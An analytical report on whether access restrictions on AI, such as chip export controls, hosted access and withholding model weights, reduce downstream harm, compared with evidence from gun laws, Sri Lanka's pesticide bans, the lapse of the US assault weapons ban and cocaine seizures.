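# Effects of Restricting Access to AI on Downstream Harm, Compared with Controls on Drugs and Weapons

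## What is restricted, and how a restriction could change harm

Access restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) are laws and decisions by AI developers that limit who can obtain the equipment for building AI systems, who can use the finished systems and who can hold a copy of one. One common reason for them is to prevent misuse, since software that helps a chemist find a medicine can also help someone find a poison. States have restricted guns, pesticides, cocaine and opioids for much longer, and researchers have had decades to count the injuries and deaths that followed, so those controls are the obvious place to look for evidence of what AI restrictions might do.

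The outcome of interest is downstream harm, meaning injury or loss that people or systems cause by using a capability. An AI model that can write a convincing fraudulent email causes no loss until someone sends the email and a recipient pays. A restriction can therefore reduce the number of people who have a capability and still leave the amount of harm about the same.

### Chips, hosted access and weights

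Training and running a large AI model takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Governments restrict these chips mainly through export controls, which forbid sending listed goods, software or technology to certain foreign destinations or persons unless the government grants a licence. The US government introduced wide-ranging controls on AI chips bound for China in October 2022. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) describe the aim as preventing what the US government considers misuse, such as domestic surveillance. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can also check who their customers are.

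Most people who use a large model do so through hosted access, which means they send requests to the provider's computers and get answers back without having a copy of the model. The provider can monitor, filter or end this use. Hosted access also lets the developer offer tiered access, giving vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the general public.

The model itself is a file of numbers, its weights, and whoever holds the file can run and alter the model. Developers can restrict access through non-publication, which means keeping the file private. (Researchers can also withhold a finding, and in extreme cases a government could put a secrecy order on a patent.) A developer that lets anyone download the file has released an open-weight model, and any safeguards then depend on users choosing to keep them. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, came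 with a safety filter that people could switch off by deleting a few lines of code. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell) points out that nobody can undo a release, even if severe harm starts to appear.

All of these measures act at some distance from the harm. An export control on chips is far removed, because someone must still install the chips, train a model and find a use for it. Closing a fraudster's account is much more direct. To estimate how either measure affects harm, we need to know how a capability contributes to an injury that also requires several other things.

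### Producers and products

The American philosopher E. A. Singer asked whether an acorn is the cause of an oak. No oak grows without an acorn, but an acorn also needs soil and water, so one in the ocean or on an iceberg yields nothing. Singer called this the producer–product relation. The Systems Thinker's *From Mechanistic to Social Systemic Thinking* condenses a 1993 talk in which the systems theorist Russell Ackoff retold the example and dated Singer's article to 1898.

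A producer differs from a cause in the strict sense, which Ackoff defines in *Ackoff's Best* as both necessary and sufficient for its effect. In *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, Ackoff (1971) wrote that one thing produces another if, within a stated environment and period, the second cannot happen without the first but the first does not guarantee the second. Every producer therefore has at least one coproducer, which may be the environment. Ackoff and the social scientist Fred Emery later used this relation in their book *On Purposeful Systems*.

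In *On Inquiring Systems* (1962), the philosopher C. West Churchman uses the example of an electric stove. Someone turns a knob, the burner heats up and some time later the water boils, but several positions of the knob would have boiled it. Churchman calls a group of things that differ in form but share a product a functional class. If a cook wants boiling water and can turn any knob to any position, the class becomes a set of alternative means to the cook's end. A restriction that fixes one knob in place stops the water from boiling only if the cook has no other way to heat it.

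Restricting access to a gun or drug may not prevent a death, because the attacker or user may find a substitute. A fatal shooting requires a gun, but it also requires ammunition, a person willing to fire, a victim within range and a wound that surgeons cannot repair in time. Without the gun, the attacker might still kill the same person with a knife. Similarly, an opioid overdose death depends on the drug, the size of the dose, the user's lost tolerance and, often, the absence of anyone nearby with the antidote. Removing the drug prevents the death unless the user finds another drug.

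Removing one producer therefore prevents the harm only if nothing replaces it in the given environment and period, two qualifications that come from Ackoff. A drug may be impossible to replace in the week after a large seizure but easy to replace a year later. A replacement may also be less harmful than the original. If an attacker switches to a knife and fewer victims die of the wounds, the restriction has reduced deaths even though the attacks continue. Churchman allowed for such differences of degree with the concept of potential producers, which are things of a kind that has yielded the product in some cases but not in others, and to which one can assign a probability.

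### A formula for harm

With probabilities in place, a simple formula covers most of what a restriction could do:

Harm = N × [a × q1 + (1 − a) × q0] × L

N is the number of would-be offenders and *a* the share of them who have access to the capability. Those with access succeed at the rate q1 and those without it at the lower rate q0. L is the loss per success. The difference between q1 and q0 is the uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success that comes from having the capability. (Debates about open-weight models turn on a related quantity, marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what was already possible with available alternatives.)

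The numbers below are invented and do not represent any real capability. There are 1,000 would-be offenders, q1 is 3%, q0 is 1%, and each success causes one unit of loss.

| Situation | Share with access | Success rate of those without access | Loss per success | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 90% | 1% | 1 | 28 |
| After it, with no substitute | 30% | 1% | 1 | 16 |
| Everyone without access finds a substitute | 30% | 2.5% | 1 | 26.5 |
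| The same, and defenders lose access too | 30% | 2.5% | 1.1 | about 29 |

In the second row, the restriction cuts access by two thirds and harm by 43%. Harm falls by less than access because some offenders succeed without the capability, so even a perfect restriction would leave 10 units of harm.

The third row shows substitution, a switch to another product or source when the first becomes scarce. The substitute is slightly worse than the original, but switching to it still cancels most of the gain from the restriction. In the fourth row, the restriction also takes the capability away from the people who defend against the offenders, so each offender's success does 10% more damage. Total harm is then higher than it was at the start.

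That last result is sensitive to who finds the substitute. In the third row, all 700 people without access find it, including the 100 who never had access. If only the 600 newly excluded people find it, harm is 25, and the extra 10% of damage brings it to 27.5, just under the original 28. The size of the loss to defenders matters just as much. To cancel the benefit of the restriction, the loss per success would have to rise by 75% without any substitute, but only by about 6% with the substitute from the third row. The argument that a restriction will backfire because it weakens defenders is therefore much stronger where offenders have a substitute.

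The formula also applies one success rate to all offenders, although their skills differ. Suppose that 90 of the 900 people who start with access are skilled and succeed 12% of the time, while the other 810 succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 3%. If the skilled 90 evade the restriction and all 600 of the people it excludes are novices, harm falls to 22 instead of 16. Access drops by the same amount as before, but the benefit is halved because the restriction excludes only the people least likely to succeed. These numbers are also invented, but the pattern is plausible for any control that takes money or expertise to evade.

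Restricting access changes *a*, and other policies change the other terms. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces a chain from a capability's development and diffusion, through its use and the initial harm, to the final impact. It lists three kinds of measures for when the capability has already spread. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, for instance through a credible threat of punishment, and in the formula it mostly lowers N. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Against phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up secrets), a company can train its staff and install tools that warn them of suspect emails. Remedy lowers L. For example, a company can keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen.

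Their reason for wanting these measures, which bears on the third row of the table, is that a given level of AI capability becomes cheaper and more widely available over time. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, a language model from the developer OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, on another estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Each additional developer could supply a substitute, so a restriction that keeps people away from a fixed level of capability probably weakens each year. The argument applies less to rules for whichever systems are the most capable at the time, and Bernardi and colleagues accept that such rules may remain feasible for longer. Even a temporary restriction can have lasting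 value if defenders use the interval, sometimes called the adaptation buffer, to prepare.

### Total harm and who suffers it

A restriction can change how harm is distributed as well as how much there is in total. Suppose the 28 units in the first row fall equally on large firms and small towns, 14 each. A restriction reduces the total to 16, but large firms pass the vetting and keep the capability for their own defence, while the towns do not. Offenders therefore shift towards the towns, which now suffer 15 units while the firms suffer 1. Total harm has fallen by 12 units, but the towns are worse off than before the restriction.

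Displacement occurs when supply, use or harm moves to another place or group instead of disappearing. It can accompany substitution but is different from it. An attacker who uses another tool against the same victim has substituted, while one who uses the same tool against a different victim has displaced the harm. A count of total injuries would not show that displacement, and researchers who studied only one town or country could mistake it for a reduction in harm.

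The formula also omits harms that the restriction itself creates. Dealers in a banned product may fight over territory, and some of the people they injure never wanted the product. Those injuries have to be added separately, as does the burden on people who never intended to hurt anyone.

### The case for targeted restriction

Anderljung and Hazell take that drawback seriously. Their argument for restricting AI capabilities covers only intentional misuse, not accidents. They divide misuse into a "Misuse Chain", in which someone acquires a capability and misuses it, the misuse does damage, and others respond. They generally prefer to act late in the chain, when more facts are available, such as what a person wrote and what he did with it. A restriction on the capability has to work without those facts. For example, someone who wants to know the best way to hack a particular network may be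 a criminal or may be on the network's security staff, and the developer often cannot tell which.

They argue that early restrictions become more attractive when later measures do too little, the potential harm is large, and there is a known way to restrict the capability without catching too many legitimate users. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example outside AI. Defence against them is difficult and deterrence risks escalation, so states try to stop others from acquiring them. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), the journal version of the argument, keeps these conditions and adds another example from outside AI, the screening of synthetic DNA orders to guard against biological weapons.

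One of Anderljung and Hazell's cases is toxin prediction. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in MegaSyn, a drug discovery program that normally penalises toxic molecules. Within hours, on a 2015 MacBook, they had a list of over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built MegaSyn from publicly available data and software, so a determined person could presumably build a replacement. To poison anyone, that person would also need ingredients, a means of synthesis and a way to spread the result. Anderljung and Hazell favour putting such programs behind hosted access, with logs and an approval process for legitimate toxicologists, but they think controls on synthesis and materials probably matter more. That seems right because, as Singer's example of the acorn suggests, the best producer to restrict is the one that is hardest to replace.

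Spear phishing, in which the fraudster tailors the message to one recipient, is a much worse candidate for restriction. A fraudulent email can look just like a marketing email, so a filter that blocks fraudulent emails will also block many marketing emails. Anderljung and Hazell settle for milder measures, such as investigating users who keep producing suspicious text.

They call the general problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose two ratios to assess it. The Value Ratio divides the total harm from misuse by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio compares how far the intervention reduces each of them. (The paper's prose puts the loss of legitimate value in the numerator, but its equation puts the reduction in misuse there. The equation fits the rest of the argument, in which a high ratio is good.) Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented per unit of legitimate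 value lost. If the result is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it loses in legitimate value.

The invented example shows how much the effect of a restriction depends on substitution. Suppose legitimate users lose 5% of the value they had been getting, whether or not people without access find a substitute. With no substitute, harm falls by 43% and the Targetedness Ratio is about 8.6, so the restriction is worthwhile even if misuse does only an eighth as much harm as legitimate use does good. If everyone without access finds the substitute, harm falls by just over 5% and the ratio drops to about 1. The restriction is then worthwhile only if misuse does roughly as much harm as legitimate use does good, which few people would say of a general-purpose AI model.

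Some costs and benefits fall on people who never use the system. If developers withhold their best models from academics, fewer outsiders can examine the models for faults. As an example of a benefit, Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that internet users would receive 300 times as much spam if firms had not invested in stopping it, and email would be less useful to everyone. The framework can account for such effects, but they mostly apply it by judgement. It gives reasons to expect that some restrictions are worthwhile, but only the results of a particular restriction can show whether it reduced harm.

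### Four questions for every case

The same four questions can be put to a ban on a pesticide and to an export control on chips.

1. **What was cut?** A rule may cover one product and leave a near equivalent on sale, or stop new sales while millions of units stay in circulation.
2. **Did availability fall?** Seizures and refused licences record effort. What counts is whether would-be users found the thing scarcer, dearer or worse, and for a traded good the effect of a higher price depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought for a one per cent change in price.
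3. **Where did the demand go?** People may have given up, waited, bought from another supplier or turned to a substitute, which could be safer than the original or more dangerous.
4. **Who bore the harm or the cost?** That includes the victims of whatever replaced the restricted product, bystanders to any illegal trade, defenders who lost a tool, and ordinary users who had to do without.

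## Guns and pesticides: restricting the means of violence

Guns and poisons are good cases for testing whether restrictions reduce harm, because police and hospitals record deaths fairly reliably. The main dispute is whether people who lose access to one weapon or poison switch to another that is just as deadly.

### Does the weapon matter?

In a 1958 book on homicide in Philadelphia, the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang argued that taking away the gun alone would prevent few shooting deaths, since the offender would use another weapon. Frank Zimring tested this claim against Chicago police records in *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968). He accepted it for gangland killers, who would use something like dynamite if they had to. For other homicides, he set out to show that many killers had not firmly decided to kill and that the most likely substitute for a gun is less deadly.

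The records supported the first point. Arguments over money, drink, domestic matters and the like led to 82% of Chicago's homicides in 1967, and in 54% of cases the police noted that the killer, the victim or both had been drinking. Only 30% of the people who died of gunshots had more than one wound. Most guns hold several rounds, so most of these killers apparently stopped while they could still fire.

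For the second point, Zimring compared how often gun and knife attacks were fatal. From 1965 to 1967 the police recorded 6,360 gun attacks, which killed 777 people, and 16,518 knife attacks, which killed 391. About 12% of gun attacks were fatal, roughly five times the 2.4% rate for knife attacks.

Zimring tested whether the ratio reflects attackers' intentions, with people who intend to kill choosing guns. He used the location of wounds as a sign of intention, in four weeks of records from late 1967. About 70% of knife attacks wounded the victim in a dangerous place such as the chest or head, compared with 56% of gun attacks, and knife attackers were more likely to strike repeatedly. He then made the assumptions least favourable to his case, counting every gun attack as serious but a knife attack only if it left a puncture wound in a dangerous place. Guns were still two and a half times as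 deadly. However, the location of a wound is only a rough guide to what the attacker intended, and the four weeks included just eight knife deaths.

Comparing guns of different calibres removes some of this difficulty, because an attacker probably thinks less about his gun's calibre than about whether to bring a gun at all. *Technologies of Violence* (Joseph Blocher and Christopher Buccafusco, 2025) cites Zimring's later finding that attacks with .38 calibre guns were more than twice as deadly as attacks with .22s. *Guns Do Kill People* (Anthony Braga and Philip Cook, The Regulatory Review, 2018) estimates that less powerful guns would have reduced gun homicides in its sample by nearly 40%, if nothing else had changed. It concludes that whether the victim of a serious assault lives depends largely on chance.

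Sceptics also argue that a gun can make violence unnecessary, because a robber may get the money without touching anyone when he might have had to use a knife. Zimring's ratio would not capture this effect because it covers only attacks. But Blocher and Buccafusco also cite Cook's finding that gun robberies are three times as likely as knife robberies to end in a death. That comparison includes robberies in which nobody was hurt, so at least for robbery, the greater deadliness of guns seems to outweigh any injuries they prevent.

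None of these comparisons can show how many people would die if guns became scarce. Zimring refused to predict that Chicago's gun deaths would fall by four fifths, and said only that removing guns would have a "quite substantial" effect. To find out, researchers need a change in access that was not a response to rising violence, a similar population whose access stayed the same, and a count of deaths by every method. If Wolfgang was right, deaths by other methods should rise by about as much as deaths by the restricted method fall.

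### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, 47 per 100,000 people, and pesticide poisoning accounted for about 80% of the deaths. Many farmers kept pesticides at home. The government had been banning the most toxic products since the 1980s, and between 2008 and 2011 it phased out imports of three more (paraquat, dimethoate and fenthion), while many other pesticides stayed on sale. A large hospital study had traced 75% of fatal pesticide poisonings to the three, according to *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024).

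Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used police data to estimate what the bans did. They projected the trend in suicides from 2001 to 2010 forward and compared it with what happened next. These are their estimates for 2015:

| Suicides in 2015 | Difference from the earlier trend | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| By pesticide | 937 fewer | 574 to 1,389 fewer |
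| By other methods | 394 more | 188 to 578 more |
| By all methods | 495 fewer | 191 to 828 fewer |

The first two rows do not add up to the third because each estimate comes from a separate statistical model. There were about half as many pesticide suicides as expected, and 14% fewer suicides overall than expected.

Substitution was larger than the article's summary implies. The rate of suicide by other methods rose only 2% between 2011 and 2015, an increase Knipe and colleagues call small, but it had been falling before the bans, and by 2015 it was 23% above the pre-ban trend. By the table's figures, extra deaths by other methods offset about 40% of the reduction in pesticide deaths. The article's text gives a higher number of extra deaths, 645, which would offset about 70%. The lower number fits better with the estimate for all suicides. With either number, total suicides still fell, contrary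 to Wolfgang's prediction.

The study has no comparison country, so its estimates depend on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, which becomes less secure with each year. Unemployment was falling and medical care may have been improving. Knipe and colleagues reply that gradual changes like these would not explain such an abrupt drop in pesticide deaths. They also tried different start dates for the post-ban period, and with 2008 as the start, pesticide suicides in 2015 were 71% below the trend instead of 51%. The direction of the effect therefore seems much more certain than its size.

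Hospital records help explain why deaths fell. Noghrehchi and colleagues followed 79,780 patients admitted to ten rural hospitals for deliberate self-poisoning between 2002 and 2019. The share who had taken a pesticide fell from 45.5% before the bans to 27.5% afterwards, while the share who had taken medicines rose from 22.6% to 45.7%. Deaths fell from about 65 per 1,000 patients to about 17. Many people were evidently still poisoning themselves, but with something less likely to kill them. Medicines may also have become easier to get in those years, which could account for some of the shift.

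From 2015, Sri Lanka also restricted four much less toxic pesticides, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Pesticides' share of self-poisonings did not change, but the death rate among patients who had taken one was about twice what the earlier pattern implied. Noghrehchi and colleagues suspect that people had switched to more toxic products that were still on sale. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the first bans, because several hospitals had stopped recruiting patients by then and there was again no comparison group. A higher death rate per patient also does not prove that more people died. The result does fit substitution, though, since restricting safer products leaves people with more dangerous ones.

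Noghrehchi and colleagues, citing an international review, state that targeted bans had no apparent adverse effect on farm costs or output. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* links the bans to large falls in suicide among young men and older women, but warns that restricting methods may not be enough for young women, who have the highest rate among women.

Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues (2020), in *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka*, cite an estimate that the country's suicide rate has fallen by 70% since 1995, saving 93,000 lives, and they credit mainly pesticide regulation. The share due to regulation is uncertain, because it is difficult to separate the effect of the bans from that of other changes in the country over two decades. Even if regulation caused a much smaller share of the decline, it would still be one of the most successful restrictions on any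 dangerous product.

### Permits to buy a gun

Farmers use up pesticides and have to buy more, so a ban soon removes them from shops and farms. Guns last for decades. A permit-to-purchase law, which requires a licence to buy a gun, limits new legal sales but does not remove guns that people already own. Such a law should therefore take effect more slowly than a pesticide ban and mostly affect people who do not yet have a gun.

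Much of the evidence comes from two American states that changed their laws in opposite directions. Connecticut introduced a permit requirement in 1995, and Missouri repealed its own in 2007. Researchers found that gun homicides fell in Connecticut and rose in Missouri relative to states that had not changed their laws. Later estimates using more years of data found a considerably smaller fall in Connecticut and a considerably larger rise in Missouri.

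That instability is the strongest criticism of these studies. Each state changed its law only once, so anything else that happened there around the same time could be mistaken for an effect of the law, and the estimate depends on which states and years the researcher uses for comparison. The usual reply is that a coincidence would have to occur twice, in opposite directions and 12 years apart. This makes an effect more plausible, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in another state.

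Reviewers of the whole literature have become more confident over time that gun licensing may reduce deaths. *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, found limited evidence that licensing reduces suicides among adults. By 2024 RAND had also found limited evidence that licensing may reduce mass shootings, according to The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence. The fifth edition of RAND's review draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. In announcing it, RAND (2026) expressed "increased confidence" that permit laws may reduce gun homicides and homicides overall.

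The finding on total homicides is more important than the one on gun homicides, which could fall just because killers switched weapons. It also addresses the objection that permits disarm potential victims. Protection is the main reason Americans give for owning a gun, and Blocher and Buccafusco point out that the features that make guns useful to criminals also make them useful for self-defence. If permit laws led to more deaths among disarmed victims than they prevented by disarming attackers, total homicides would rise. RAND cautiously concludes that the laws "may reduce" them.

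Other reviewers are less cautious. *Firearm licensing laws*, a page from the American public health programme County Health Rankings, calls the evidence strong, citing in part the lower rates of gun death in states with permit laws. But those states may differ from the rest in many other ways, so RAND's more hesitant view seems the better guide. That view does not imply that gun laws fail. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* explains that evidence is often inadequate because the research is difficult and governments have funded little of it.

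### The assault weapons ban and homicides in Mexico

Studies of state gun laws usually count deaths within the state, but people carry guns across borders. In September 1994 the US Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons, including AK-type rifles and the AR-15, and of magazines that hold more than ten rounds. The law was written to expire after ten years, and when it did in 2004, shops in Texas, Arizona and New Mexico could sell the weapons again. California still had its own ban, passed in 1989.

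*Cross-Border Spillover* (Dube, Dube and García-Ponce, 2013) used this to measure the effect on Mexico, which had a single legal gun shop. US authorities traced about 90% of the crime guns that Mexico submitted to them in 2006 back to the United States, though Mexico submitted only about a quarter of the guns it seized. The expiry date was fixed ten years in advance, so it could not have been a response to violence in Mexico. If the weapons increased violence, homicides should have risen more in Mexican municipalities near Texas, Arizona and New Mexico than in those near California.

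The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in homicides near California after 2004 from the change near the three states. This cancels out anything that affected the whole border equally, such as a national recession. For municipalities directly on the border, the subtraction gives about 160 additional deaths a year. The main estimate compares 106 municipalities within 100 miles of the border by their distance from the nearest crossing outside California, and adjusts for drug seizures, income and migration. It is 238 additional deaths a year, or 21% of all homicides in the area in 2005 and 2006.

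The estimated increase in gun homicides alone is 235, nearly the same as the increase in all homicides. If the killers had only been switching from other weapons to rifles, gun homicides would have risen but the total would have stayed about the same.

Two further results suggest that rifles caused the rise in homicides. The Mexican army seized more rifles near the three states after 2004 but not significantly more handguns, and homicides rose within three months of the ban's expiry. Dube and colleagues found no similar pattern in accidents, suicides or killings without guns.

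A serious weakness of the comparison is that only three of the 38 border municipalities adjoin California, and the Tijuana cartel controlled that territory while other cartels held the crossings further east. A war between cartels near Texas could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the rifles. Dube and colleagues limited their study to 2002–2006, before the Mexican government's military campaign against the cartels, and the result held when they left out the municipalities closest to each of the three states in turn. However, the drug seizures they adjusted for are an imperfect measure of cartel conflict, and a rivalry that flared up in early 2005 would be hard to rule out.

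Another problem is that the start of the ban in 1994 had no detectable effect on Mexican homicides, although it should have prevented some if access to rifles increases killing. Dube and colleagues answer that the guns already in Mexico still worked. They also argue that in the early 1990s understandings between traffickers and Mexico's long-ruling party kept violence down, and that these broke down as elections became competitive. Consistent with this, they estimate 118 additional deaths a year after 2004 if every municipality had had an average level of electoral competition, and 444 if competition had been one standard deviation higher. They acknowledge that the two periods also differed in other ways, including the amount of cross-border trade. The study is therefore good evidence that loosening a restriction can increase deaths, but weaker evidence that tightening it again would prevent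 as many. Dube and colleagues expect a new ban to work slowly because Mexico now has a stockpile of guns.

The study also shows that measuring a law's effects within only one country can be misleading. Earlier research had found that the federal ban had small or mixed effects on crime in the United States, so an American evaluation could reasonably have concluded that the law made little difference. Dube and colleagues estimate that its expiry caused substantial harm to people in Mexico, who had no vote on it, and that the effect was larger among young men with little education. California's stricter law appears to have protected people on the Mexican side of its border.

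### Impulsive and planned acts

Restrictions often work by causing delay. Someone who cannot find a gun or a poison at home has to go out to get one, and by then the argument or crisis may have passed. Delay is less likely to stop someone who has planned a killing for a month, because they can spend another week looking for a different weapon.

Many people who attempt suicide do so very soon after deciding to. Blocher and Buccafusco cite interviews with 153 young people who had survived a nearly fatal attempt. About a quarter said they had made the attempt less than five minutes after deciding to, and 71% said less than an hour. The interviews exclude people who died, who may have planned for longer. They also don't show how long the wish to die would have lasted without access to the means, but they do suggest that the means available during that hour matter a great deal.

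Waiting periods for gun purchases test fairly directly whether restricting access prevents deaths, because they delay a buyer without permanently denying him a gun. If intentions were fixed, the delay would only postpone deaths. RAND found moderate evidence in 2020 that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides. The evidence is stronger for laws that require adults to store guns away from children. According to We Are The Mighty, a military news site, RAND's latest review gives its highest rating to the evidence that these laws reduce gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among young people. A locked cabinet may delay a teenager long enough for an impulse to pass, though it will not stop a determined adult who has the key.

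Delay helps only if the next available means is less deadly. Sri Lanka's first bans left people with less lethal poisons, so even those who substituted were more likely to survive. The later limits on milder pesticides apparently pushed people toward more lethal means. People were probably just as impulsive in both cases, and the main difference was what they could use instead.

Planning weakens a restriction because it gives people time to look for a close substitute, but they do not always find one. Mexico's cartels had money, smugglers and time, and Dube and colleagues note that before 2004 the cartels could in principle have bought rifles on other black markets, such as those in Central America. Homicides still rose once the rifles went on sale across the border. Smuggling was risky and expensive, especially over long distances, so rifles from elsewhere were probably more expensive or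 harder to get in quantity. A restriction can therefore still reduce harm from an organised group by raising the cost of each additional weapon. It is much less likely to stop a single planned killing, which needs only one weapon.

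## Cocaine: seizures at the source and violence along the route

Traffickers fight over who gets to sell and transport cocaine, and making it scarcer may give them more reason to fight. A pesticide ban gives hardly anyone a similar motive for violence. Governments have spent decades seizing cocaine and destroying the coca plants it comes from, so researchers have been able to study what happened to violence in the countries that produce and ship it.

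### How drugs lead to violence

In *The Drugs/Violence Nexus* (1985), Paul Goldstein described three ways in which drugs produce violence, based largely on interviews with drug users in New York. One is psychopharmacological violence, in which the drug itself may make someone violent. He thought alcohol, stimulants, barbiturates and PCP were the most likely to have this effect. Heroin tends to calm people, but withdrawal from it makes them irritable. Sex workers who used heroin told Goldstein they preferred to talk a client out of his money but might attack him when in withdrawal.

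Users may also rob people to pay for an expensive drug, which is called economic compulsive violence. Most heroin users apparently avoid this if they can get the money another way, such as by shoplifting or selling drugs.

Systemic violence comes from the drug trade itself. A dealer cannot sue a customer who refuses to pay, or call the police when someone steals his stock, so he relies on force. Goldstein describes a New York heroin supplier whose street dealers were keeping too much of the money. The supplier's men beat one of the dealers with iron pipes and drove a car over his legs, and the supplier then advised the dealer's supervisor to keep tighter control.

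Goldstein believed that most violence among drug users was systemic, but he called this an impression. Crime statistics did not record whether an assault was related to drugs, and victims hid the connection. None of his interviewees who had spoken to the police after an attack over a drug debt or fake drugs had given the real reason. Later writers have mostly wanted to widen his scheme. Collins (1990), in *Summary Thoughts About Drugs and Violence*, argued for adding other risk factors, and Liem and Moeller, in *Revisiting Goldstein's Drugs‑Violence Nexus*, want it to cover synthetic drugs and online sales.

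A cut in supply should reduce violence by intoxicated people because users take less of the drug, although withdrawal may make some of them more aggressive for a while. The effect on robbery depends on how much users spend. If they cut back too little to offset the higher price, they need more money than before. Systemic violence probably also depends on this spending, because the money goes to sellers. A shortage could therefore reduce drug use but lead to more robberies and more killings among traffickers.

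### Why a shortage can raise revenue

Whether spending goes up depends on the price elasticity of demand. Suppose the elasticity is −0.5, so that a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by 0.5%, and a shortage raises the price by 20%. Buyers then take 10% less. Revenue is price times quantity, so it becomes 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times what it was, an increase of 8%. The result changes a lot with the elasticity:

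| Elasticity | Change in price | Change in quantity | Change in sellers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +20% | −4% | +15% |
| −0.5 | +20% | −10% | +8% |
| −1.5 | +20% | −30% | −16% |

For small changes, the percentage change in revenue is the percentage change in price plus the percentage change in quantity. The percentage change in quantity is the elasticity times the percentage change in price, so revenue changes by (1 + elasticity) times the percentage change in price. A price rise therefore increases revenue when the elasticity is between 0 and −1 (economists call such demand inelastic) and reduces it when the elasticity is below −1. For a price rise as large as 20%, the formula is only approximate. With an elasticity of −0.5, it gives a 10% increase in revenue, but the actual increase is 8%.

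*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) builds a model of drug enforcement on this result. Police raise traffickers' costs by confiscating drugs, imprisoning some traffickers and forcing the rest to hide what they do. Competing traffickers pass these costs on to buyers through higher prices, and revenue equals the total cost of supplying the drug. If demand is inelastic, stricter enforcement therefore draws more money and labour into the drug trade even as people consume less.

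They conclude that with an elasticity of −0.5, even before counting the cost of police and prisons, a war on drugs makes society better off only if the harm that drug use does to others is more than twice its value to the users. A tax on legal sales could raise the price at least as much, and the government would receive the money.

The model does not by itself imply more violence, because the extra revenue in it only covers extra costs, so traffickers are no richer on average. Those who avoid arrest earn more, because the price also has to make up for the losses of those who are caught. To predict more killing from higher revenue, we have to assume that a group can keep some of the revenue by controlling territory. Castillo and Kronick (2020), in *The Logic of Violence in Drug War*, similarly argue that seizures can raise traffickers' profits and that higher profits fuel violence. They add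 that killing cartel leaders makes crime bosses short-sighted, which also leads to fighting.

Becker and colleagues write that no reliable estimates of the elasticity of demand exist for illegal drugs, because data on prices and quantities are scarce. Most of the estimates they found were below one in size and centered on about one half, though they varied widely and a few were above one. People also adjust more to a price change over several years than over a month. A shortage might therefore raise revenue at first and lower it later, after some users have quit and other people have decided not to start.

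### Colombian seizures and Mexican homicides

The best-known test of the argument uses cocaine seizures in Colombia to explain killings in Mexico. In 2006 the Colombian government shifted its focus from eradicating coca crops to seizing shipments and destroying laboratories. Its cocaine seizures rose from 127 tonnes that year to 203 tonnes in 2009. Mexican cartels bought most of their cocaine from Colombia and smuggled it into the United States. Homicides in Mexico rose from 8,686 in 2007 to 25,329 in 2010, and an estimated 15,258 of the 2010 killings were drug-related.

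The two trends could easily be a coincidence, because Mexico's president, Felipe Calderón, started a war on the cartels in late 2006. *Scarcity without Leviathan* (Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, 2019) therefore compared individual months from December 2006 to December 2010. Colombian seizures varied widely from month to month, depending on which operations succeeded. Once the long-term trends are removed, there is little reason for months with large Colombian seizures to be more violent in Mexico, unless the loss of cocaine causes the violence.

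They found that a 1% increase in monthly seizures raised Mexico's homicide rate by between 0.059% and 0.091%. In the fifth of municipalities closest to the US border, the increase was between 0.119% and 0.161%. Violence rose more in municipalities where cartels operated, but only if there were at least two of them. The effect was also larger in places that had historically supported Calderón's party, the PAN, where the government arrested cartel leaders more often. These patterns fit the idea that rival groups were fighting over more valuable territory.

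Castillo and colleagues estimate that the fall in Colombia's net cocaine supply between 2006 and 2009, from about 520 tonnes a year to 200, explains 10% to 14% of the increase in Mexico's homicide rate and a quarter of the additional increase in the north. In a 2014 working paper of the same title, they estimated that scarcity explained 21.2% of the increase in homicides in the north and 46% of the increase in drug-related homicides there. The 2014 figures cover a different area and period, so they don't contradict the later ones, but they are easy to mistake for national estimates.

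The national figure of 10% to 14% depends on the assumption that other reductions in supply had an effect similar to that of seizures. Seizures rose by 76 tonnes while net supply fell by about 320 tonnes, so most of the fall must have come from lower estimated production. If we apply the monthly estimate to the 60% increase in seizures alone, it predicts only about 3% to 5% more homicides, while homicides in the country nearly tripled.

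Another difficulty is that the annual totals can't show that traffickers' revenue rose, so the argument has to rest on the monthly comparison. The US price of a pure gram of cocaine, bought in small amounts, rose 37%, from about $135 in 2006 to $185 in 2009. At that price, revenue rises only if sales fall by less than 27%, but Colombia's net supply had fallen by about 62%. If American sales had fallen as much, traffickers would have earned far less than before. Sales may have fallen less, because Peru and Bolivia also produce cocaine, buyers elsewhere may have absorbed some of the loss, and production estimates are rough.

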